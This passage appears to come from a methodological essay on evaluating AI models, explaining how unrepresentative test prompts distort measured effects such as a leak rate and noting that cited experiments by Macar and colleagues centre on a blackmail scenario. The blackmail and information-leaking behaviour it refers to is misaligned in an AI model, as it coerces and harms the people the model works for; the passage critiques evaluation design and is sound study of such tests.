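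**Unrepresentative prompts.** An instruction might raise the leak rate by 20 percentage points when a document mentions an attachment and have no effect otherwise. If half the test documents mention attachments, the average effect will be 10 points. If only one document in a hundred mentions one in real use, the true average will be 0.2 points. An evaluator who knows both proportions can reweight the results, but only for differences they have thought to measure. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments mostly concern specific prompts, such as the blackmail scenario. Sampling more continuations from those prompts would not show how the models reason in other situations.
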